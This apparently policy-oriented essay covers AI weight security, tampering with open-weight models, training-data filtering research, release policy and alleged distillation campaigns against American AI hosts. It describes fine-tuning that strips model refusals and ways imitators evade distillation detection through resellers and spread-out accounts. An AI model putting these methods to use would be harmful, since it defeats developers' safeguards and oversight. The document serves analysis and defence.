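The SL5 standard is still a preliminary draft, published in March 2026. The task force behind it includes security engineers from leading AI companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on whatever takes longest, such as buildings and chips. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Even if the task force meets its target, the most capable models will probably remain vulnerable to theft by a determined state for at least another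 year or two.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with models that companies use internally. Some of these don't refuse requests, and some can reach the systems that train other models. This order seems sensible because an internal model doesn't serve millions of customers, which would make a tight limit on outgoing data much less disruptive.

### What has gone missing so far

Some weights have leaked. RAND cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a second leak that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model as of December 2025, and there still appears to be none in early December 2026. The Financial Times story was about weak defences and didn't report a theft.

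There have been other kinds of near misses. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The hacker apparently got no training data or algorithms, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, and OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began its limited release. They could use the model, which is much less serious than having the weights, because Anthropic could still cut them off.

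The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Why a loss can't be undone

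A developer can't disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the copy runs without any contact with the developer.

Even if the police erased all of the thief's computers, another copy might exist elsewhere. If the thief had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but as Barnett points out, it would be extremely hard to check that they had succeeded.

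Even if a developer kept tamper-proof logs of everything that happened to the weights during training, someone might still recover the weights from physical traces the logs wouldn't show, such as a chip's power use. Barnett adds that the developer may be the hardest party to rule out. A government that has ordered a company to delete a model has to consider that the company's own engineers could extract the weights much more easily than an outsider could. If surveillance begins only after the order, it can't detect a copy that someone has already taken.

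Detection is most useful before the transfer finishes, because investigators may later be able to tell where a suspicious model came from, but they can't recover every copy. Even a slow security team has time to notice a transfer that takes 20 years, but it will probably discover a two-hour transfer only afterwards.

### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts thought that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. For now the pessimists have the better case. The SL5 standard assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND considers it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state, and a company that sells access to its model has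 to be connected to the internet. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

But very few attackers can mount an operation like that, and those few also have other targets to use it against. Thiergart argues that developers can at least make attacks much more expensive. A company that really met SL3 would probably keep out most criminals and disgruntled employees. At SL4, even a leading state would usually have to use one of its few top-priority operations to get in. Doubts about whether SL5 can work are a reason to be careful about training a model that would need it, but they don't weaken the case for reaching SL3 or SL4.

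The benefit of keeping out most attackers depends on what a successful attacker does with the weights. If one thief publishes them, everyone the defences had stopped can get them too. A state would usually have reason to keep a stolen model to itself, since publishing it would also help its rivals, but it might share the model with an ally or have it stolen in turn.

Attackers are also getting stronger. RAND's estimates of each kind of attacker's abilities date from 2024, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the newest models may now rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a criminal gang may soon be able to carry out attacks that used to require a state's resources. A company that stays at SL3 could then be vulnerable to some of the attackers SL3 was meant to stop. Defenders can use these models too, and the leading developers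 have the best ones, but they have to fix the flaws they find before someone else exploits them.

A state that fails to get the weights may try to steal the developer's training methods, which RAND considers harder to protect because the knowledge is spread widely.

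## What can be done with weights once they are published or stolen?

Anyone who downloads published weights or steals closed ones can run, copy and change them as they like. A thief usually gets a better model, since the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones. Researchers mostly study published models, which they can get legally, but most of their findings should apply to stolen ones too.

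### What the weights add to a hosted service

A company that hosts a model can log requests, screen the answers and close accounts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that none of these controls work on a copy that someone else is running. A host can also correct a flaw for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, and anyone who found the flaw useful will keep the old one.

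Hosting a model protects it only partly, because some hosts sell fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the model's safeguards.

Few people have the chips and skill to fine-tune the largest open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. The paper, a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, also explains that this protection may not last, because a capable team that removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered version for people without that skill to download. They would still need enough chips to run it, or a host willing to run it for them.

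Weights can also help someone attack a different model. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers may look for weaknesses in an open-weight model, where no provider is monitoring them, and then try to exploit the same weaknesses in similar closed models.

### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

An attacker can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals or to add knowledge it lacks. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may already have learned the answer, in which case the attacker only has to stop it refusing. If the model never learned the answer, the attacker has to find suitable training material and train the model on it. This takes more resources and is closer to rebuilding the model, because the attacker has to supply part of what the original training left out.

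OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

The model's refusals were easy to remove. After some extra training that rewarded it for complying, it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

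Adding ability was harder. The researchers trained the model further on specialist biology material and on using a web browser. Its scores rose on many biology tests, but most of the gain came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser. It beat the human expert baseline on one test of long written answers but fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it scored one point above o3, an earlier closed model, on one measure and below it on the others. On four outside tests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

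Extra training for hacking achieved even less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

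OpenAI wanted to release this model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, but it also used better training methods than most attackers have. The more important limitations are that its training sets were fairly small and that it didn't try adding back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

The hacking result is also specific to one model from 2025. A year later, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits, so an attacker who starts from a model like that has much less to add. As published models improve, attackers can do more kinds of harm just by removing refusals. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

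For a small group, this makes weights valuable even when they need some work, because fine-tuning can start immediately.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learns how to make a pathogen, removing its refusals won't reveal the method. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protection lasts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got all the text, but for others they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version of the filter, a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

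The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about potentially dangerous biology, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

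300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text, though. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can do this much could easily do more, but they expect good training material to be the harder thing to get. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. Documents that taught someone to make a weapon would presumably need rarer expertise.

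If that is right, filtering should stop someone who just downloads a tool for removing refusals, but probably not a state with its own weapons scientists, who might not need the model's knowledge anyway.

Filtering is much less effective when a model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions along with passages containing the answers, and the models did well. A second defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood both the passages and fine-tuning. They argue that if an attacker can find the information by searching, the model adds little. That seems too reassuring for current models, which can read and combine many sources that a novice would struggle with. Access to a browser was also one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology.

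Removing only some of the biology data from training may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

### Newer work on making models resist tampering

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering. The researchers removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to train the model on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

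| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

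At the largest size, suppression made the attack about 20 times longer, with little loss of general ability and some loss in biology, the subject closest to the suppressed knowledge. This advantage grew with model size. But even an attack of 2.09 million tokens uses only about one ten-thousandth as many tokens as the model's original training, and the best open-weight models are over a thousand times larger than any in this experiment.

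Filtering alone looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text partly by picking up its vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer specialised questions. Medicine also overlaps more with ordinary writing than biological weapons do, so more medical content remains in the training data after filtering. Neither number measures how long a safeguard would last in a frontier model.

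A more precise filter could help with the overlap. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often appears in otherwise useful documents, so deleting whole documents also removes good data. Filtering individual tokens avoids some of that loss. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained, an attacker needed roughly twice as much medical text after token filtering as after document filtering.

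Filtering seems to work best for specific facts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image models trained on filtered images still produced some unsafe pictures, and that further training on only safe images made the problem worse. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the biology knowledge that filtering had kept out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs particular documents to learn a scientific fact but can pick up a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm, from almost anything. Hacking is probably hard to filter out too, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove.

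Researchers test defences in such different ways that it is hard to say which is best. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis and offers a common set of tests, which it used to compare 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. A defence that looks strong in its own paper can fail quickly in other tests. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" knowledge. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call careful filtering of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release.

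Filtering could also reduce the damage from theft. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could keep sensitive biology information in a separate database that only trusted users can access. Someone who stole the weights but not the database would then get a model without that knowledge. This is one of the few protections that still work after the weights are stolen, though it would make the model less convenient for legitimate biologists.

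### How much danger one release adds

No safeguard is certain to last, so a developer has to decide whether to publish a model that people will probably modify. A common approach is to assess marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues for comparing a release with existing technology and defences. It also warns against assuming that a hosted model is safe, since people get around its safeguards too. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described broad agreement on judging openness this way.

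OpenAI used the idea for gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) assessed whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and reported that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well. The real difference may have been even smaller, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm but not the models it was compared with.

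One objection is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model raises some risk by 5% over the last one, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and attributes it to baselines that keep moving. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a new model shouldn't be judged more leniently because poorly protected models are already widespread. Wallace and colleagues, whose case for release relied partly on marginal risk, also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump.

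Competition makes this worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies count their rivals' expected models as part of the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it thinks the others will. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind for a safety framework that lets it justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with that of competitors.

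Marginal risk still seems the right measure for a developer whose model matches one already available, since withholding it would protect almost nobody. It works badly as the only rule for the whole industry, because it sets no upper limit on the danger of released models. Governments or companies also need a fixed limit, such as a level of help in making a pathogen that no open-weight model should give a novice.

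By the same measure, stealing and publishing a leading closed model would usually add more danger than releasing an ordinary open-weight model, because no freely available model would already match it. The difference would shrink over the following months as open-weight models caught up.

### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights think withholding them has serious drawbacks. Researchers need the weights for much of the work on how models function internally and to check companies' claims about them. Much of the research on tamper resistance would be impossible if every model were available only through an API. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could test them.

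Openness also gives users control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of a language that large developers neglect can adapt a model to it. Security teams can study and modify a model on their own machines, and they don't lose it if the provider withdraws access. The US order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models shows that such a withdrawal can happen.

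Supporters of open weights say they may be the only realistic way for countries with few chips to have advanced AI of their own. A country that can't train a model can still download one and adapt it to local needs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 of the regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52.

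The paper also argues that restrictions may push people toward tools that are harder to supervise. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. A broad ban on open weights could plausibly have a similar effect. But the survey was about staff using public chatbots, so it is weak evidence of whether a pathogen-maker could find a substitute for a model that nobody had published.

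The benefits and the dangers may come from different models. A ministry with a few ordinary servers can't run a model that needs 16 H200s, so it will mostly use smaller ones. A publishing limit that applied only to the most capable models would leave the smaller ones available. Some benefits would still be lost, because developers often use large models to improve small ones, and a local company with enough chips could host a large model for others.

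*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how much advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy. Estimates for open-source software suggest large benefits, but such software rarely poses risks as severe as helping someone start a pandemic.

### Releasing models in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose making a model more open only as evidence of its safety accumulates. A developer can start by giving access to auditors and selected researchers, then offer a hosted service, and publish the weights last. Each step before publication lets more people look for problems while the developer can still withdraw the model.

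Tse and colleagues turn this into a system with three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full if the risk would stay acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or gradual release, and a red-zone model gets none until the developer has reduced the risk. They recommend stricter limits for published models than for hosted models of the same ability, because a developer can't rely on monitoring after publication. A model's zone also depends on how well society can cope with the risk, so better screening of DNA orders, for example, could make a given model safer to publish.

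Z.ai released GLM-5.3 roughly in this way. According to a framework that Z.ai helped write, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The published model was still strong enough at hacking to worry Anthropic. The staged release gave security teams some time to prepare, but it didn't keep that ability from spreading.

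A few weeks' warning helps much less against pathogens than against hacking. If a model could substantially help someone make a pathogen, a staged release would protect people only if the developer were willing to stop before the last step. Even then, another company might publish an equivalent model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer can release a model that another would consider too dangerous, because developers have no common standard for deciding what to release.

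## Is distillation a way of copying or a way of rebuilding?

A company that keeps its weights private still gives customers the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on them. Several American companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. Distillation resembles copying because it depends on access to someone else's model, which the host can refuse. It also resembles rebuilding, because the imitator never gets the weights and still has to train a model. The closer comparison depends on how much of the new model's ability came from the old one, which outsiders can rarely measure.

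### From prompts to a trained student

The imitator starts by choosing prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing bugs in code. It can write them itself or have the teacher model write them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some developers used its model Claude to generate tens of thousands of different tasks.

The imitator then sends its prompts and saves the answers. Answers that include the reasoning are the most useful, because a student learns little about how to solve a hard problem from the final answer alone. Many hosts hide their models' full reasoning, so an imitator may show the teacher a finished answer and ask it to write out reasoning that could have led to it. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek did this with Claude. This reconstructed reasoning may differ from how the model reached the answer, but a student can still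 learn from it.

Some of the answers will be wrong, so the imitator filters them. It can test the code, check mathematical answers against known solutions, and delete refusals.

The last step is fine-tuning. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. For an answer of T tokens, the quantity to reduce is:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

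Here p is the student's probability for the teacher's next token, and the sum covers every token in the answer. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22.

Someone who has the teacher's weights can get more information from each answer. At every step the teacher calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the student can learn to match all these probabilities, including those of likely tokens that didn't appear in the answer. A hosted service usually returns only the text. Open-weight models are therefore convenient teachers, and no host monitors their use.

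The teacher model can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Scoring is easy for a mathematics problem but hard for a legal memo. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. Those grades would let a student model improve through its own attempts without imitating Claude's wording.

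### What the imitator still has to supply

Fine-tuning on good answers only works well if the student model already knows a lot. The imitator needs a pre-trained base model, which it must train or download, and the chips and engineers to run the later training. It must also supply practice tasks and computing power for any reinforcement learning.

A rough calculation shows that an imitator clearly has to do most of the training itself unless it downloads a base model. The largest campaign with a published size involved 28.8 million exchanges. If each one produced 1,000 tokens of usable text, the imitator would have about 29 billion tokens, which is about 0.2% of the 15 trillion that a developer might use for pre-training. The computing needed to train a given model rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so one pass through the answers would also take about 0.2% as much computing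 as pre-training. Even with 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure would be only 2%. The tokens per exchange and the 15 trillion are assumptions, and reinforcement learning would require additional computing.

A small share of the text can still make a big difference at the fine-tuning stage. It is also cheap to buy, since 29 billion tokens would cost about $430,000, assuming a price of $15 per million. Producing equally good examples without a stronger model could cost far more, because people would have to write them or the developer would have to find them through its own experiments.

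The student learns only what the prompts bring out. If the host refuses to answer questions about pathogens, the imitator can't collect those answers without getting past the safeguards. General skills still carry over, and a model that is better at programming is usually better at hacking. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, so a student could have fewer dangerous facts than its teacher but be more likely to share them.

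### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation of their models. Lawfare mentions a Google case with 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

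Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, data attached to requests, the infrastructure behind the accounts and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

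In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of a still larger campaign. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the alleged campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

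Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes more cases and covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site, Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, including the phone maker Xiaomi.

The US government made its fullest accusation the same month, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The document says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development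 strategy. It also says that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

Chinese officials had already called similar accusations groundless. Some critics outside China find the complaint hypocritical because American developers trained their models on other people's writing. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's February accusations alongside the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

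### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and hasn't published the logs behind them. But it gave specific numbers and methods, other companies reported similar activity, and the agencies later backed the general claim. It seems well established that these Chinese companies used American models on a large scale, but how much this contributed to their own models is much less certain.

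The exchange counts probably include some ordinary work. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software, and that Chinese companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. An engineer at one of these companies who asks Claude to fix a bug breaks Anthropic's regional rules, but the answer may never become training data.

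The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as V3.2, which came out that December. That would explain why the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not why the advisory dates the distillation to mid-2025 or earlier. The advisory is therefore a poor guide to which models' answers were used to train each DeepSeek model.

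The agencies also publish nothing that establishes that distillation is the core of these companies' work. A host can see from its logs what a customer asked for, but not what share of the customer's training data came from the answers or how well the customer's model would have done without them.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 in July raised these questions together. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop it. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios said Moonshot had an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models. He also alleged that the company had acquired servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand.

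*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported a quick reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so the accusations implied that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in just 15 days. Other critics called the accusations reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

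Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first launch, on June 9. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the model's restriction to June 12, so Moonshot could have had a few more days of access. More importantly, a company can use distillation at the end of development to improve a model that already works. At the rate Anthropic reported for the Alibaba-linked accounts, 15 days would be enough to collect 9.6 million exchanges. The timing does rule out Moonshot having built K3 from scratch out of Fable's answers, but Kratsios hadn't claimed that it did so.

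K3 also sometimes identified itself as Claude, which was further evidence. *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article in the Russian news outlet The Insider, describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, that found this in a significant share of answers. Training on Claude's answers could cause it, but so could training on web pages where other people had posted them. These misidentifications also can't show which Claude model was involved, and Anthropic had accused Moonshot five months earlier of using older ones. Investigators have better tests of a model's origins, though these also have limits.

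K3's relative weakness at hacking is consistent with distillation that transferred only some of Fable's abilities. Anthropic's September report describes safeguards on Fable that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful hacking tasks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have few good examples of hacking to learn from. Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking.

In September the agencies repeated that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, but gave no amount. Moonshot probably did train on Claude's answers in some form, but it is still unclear whether Fable's answers made much difference to K3. The allegation about GB300 chips counts against the idea that K3 is simply a copy, because a company that could build a frontier model from saved conversations would have much less need for restricted chips.

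### How hosts look for distillation

A single request made for distillation usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the agencies' advisory, such as accounts that are never idle and new subscriptions that reach maximum use almost immediately. Honest customers can also produce all of these signs.

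| Sign | Honest customers who may show it | How an imitator can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts with shared payment details or matching timing | A company with many staff | Buy access through several resellers |
| Heavy use day and night | A business running automated agents | Spread requests over more accounts |
| Repetitive prompts about one skill | Researchers testing a model | Mix in other people's requests |
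| Sudden changes in identifying data | Travellers and people using privacy tools | Use a service that removes the data |

Distillation is hard to detect by looking at accounts one by one. The Alibaba-linked accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, no more than a keen individual might send. Limits on outgoing data, which can slow the theft of weights, also do little to prevent distillation. At four bytes per token, 29 billion tokens would take up about 115 GB, or less than 5 MB per account.

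Even a fairly accurate detector would flag many honest customers. Suppose a host has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to imitators, and its detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 imitators and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so only 18% of the flagged accounts would belong to imitators. Hosts therefore look for links between accounts, which are less likely to be coincidental.

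### Why intermediaries make this harder

Many imitators buy access from resellers that the agencies call "transfer stations", which get around regional restrictions. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Other requests arrive through cloud companies or services that offer many models, some of which automatically remove information about the user.

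A reseller can also save the conversations that pass through it and sell them as training data. The prompts come from real people with ordinary purposes, so they don't look repetitive or coordinated. The company that trains on the logs may never have had an account with the host, in which case the host has no queries from which to detect it.

The host can still act against the reseller. It only has to show that the reseller is breaking its rules on who may have access, not that anyone is distilling its model. This seems more promising than guessing the purpose of each request. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also been sharing information about such activity since April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This should help when an imitator spreads its requests across several companies, but not much with logs that have already been sold.

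### Making the answers less useful

A host can also leave an account open but make the answers it receives less useful for training. The agencies suggest shortening the model's reasoning, varying its style or quietly sending suspected imitators to a weaker model. For confirmed distillation, they recommend altering the answers without telling the customer.

If a developer closes a suspected imitator's account, the imitator knows to open another, whereas subtly altering the answers might spoil weeks of data collection before anyone notices. But some imitators already check the quality of the answers they receive and switch automatically to another route when blocked. Many suspected accounts will also belong to honest customers, so a hospital or a software company could get worse answers without knowing why. Secretly altering answers seems justified only when the evidence is strong, and for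 weaker suspicions an identity check does less damage.

Hiding or shortening the model's reasoning for everyone avoids singling people out, but it makes the service less useful because customers can't check how the model reached its answer.

### How much time distillation saves

There is no good public estimate of how much distillation shortens the capability lag. Anthropic writes that distillation lets competitors gain abilities in "a fraction of the time", and the agencies say it significantly shortens development, but neither says by how many months. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data, but they don't give a corrected figure.

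The lag for Chinese models is forecast to grow from about three months to nine. This six-month increase combines the effects of the new restrictions on distillation and on rented chips, so it is a very rough ceiling on the effect of the distillation restrictions alone.

A controlled experiment could better separate the teacher's contribution from everything else. Researchers could take two copies of one base model, train one with a stronger model's answers and the other without them, and measure how much extra work the second needed to catch up. The result would apply only to that base model and the skill tested.

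Distillation has a built-in delay, because an imitator can't start until it has access to the teacher, and it must then collect answers, train on them and test the result. A developer working independently doesn't have to wait for anyone's release. If a company kept its best model for internal use, as the SL5 standard envisages, distillers would get nothing from it, but a rival with similar ideas and enough chips could still build an equally capable model.

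### What the US government has done

On April 23, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation by foreign companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that it commits the administration to sharing information with companies and coordinating their defences. Kratsios wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in Asia Times. But according to ASIS International's summary of the memo, foreign companies could release products that did about as well on selected benchmarks for much less money. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories much, and the agencies' September advisory describes campaigns still going on in mid-2026.

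According to GovExec (2026), a presidential memorandum issued in June directs senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with companies to keep advanced models from being stolen or copied, and it treats distillation as part of that problem.

Congress has a more detailed proposal, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). Its official title begins "To prevent foreign adversaries from threatening the national security of the United States". Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later.

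As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The department would publish their names, and the president could block their property in the United States. Officials would also vote on whether to put later offenders on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. Resellers that knowingly provide forbidden access could face the same penalties.

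The bill defines an extraction attack as unauthorised use of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The querying must also get around an access control, use false credentials or break terms of service that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, or from how well their timing fitted another model's development.

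This gives private contracts a lot of influence over foreign policy. A company that rewrote its terms could change which foreign developers risked sanctions. The inference rule would also make the law depend on unreliable detection, since an honest researcher's tests can look like distillation. But the sanctions are optional, and the law would be almost unusable if it required proof of what a foreign company did with the answers inside its own data centre.

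FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports the bill and argues that passing it would close a loophole in chip controls, because Chinese companies distil American models instead of training their own. This overstates how much training distillation replaces. Anthropic argues more carefully that distillation weakens chip controls, but that distilling at scale still requires advanced chips.

Congress may act on chips before it acts on distillation. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported in early December that leaders had approved three measures for the annual defence bill, all aimed at China's access to advanced chips or the equipment to make them. It is less clear whether the final bill will also include an amendment on distillation.

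### The case for each classification

One reason to call distillation copying is that some of the imitator's ability comes from the original model. The first developer paid for the failed experiments that made its model good, and the imitator gets some of the benefit for the price of the model's answers. Without the original model, the imitator would not have this training data. RAND includes distillation among the ways to get at a model, and H.R. 8283 even lists weights among the things that extraction attacks acquire.

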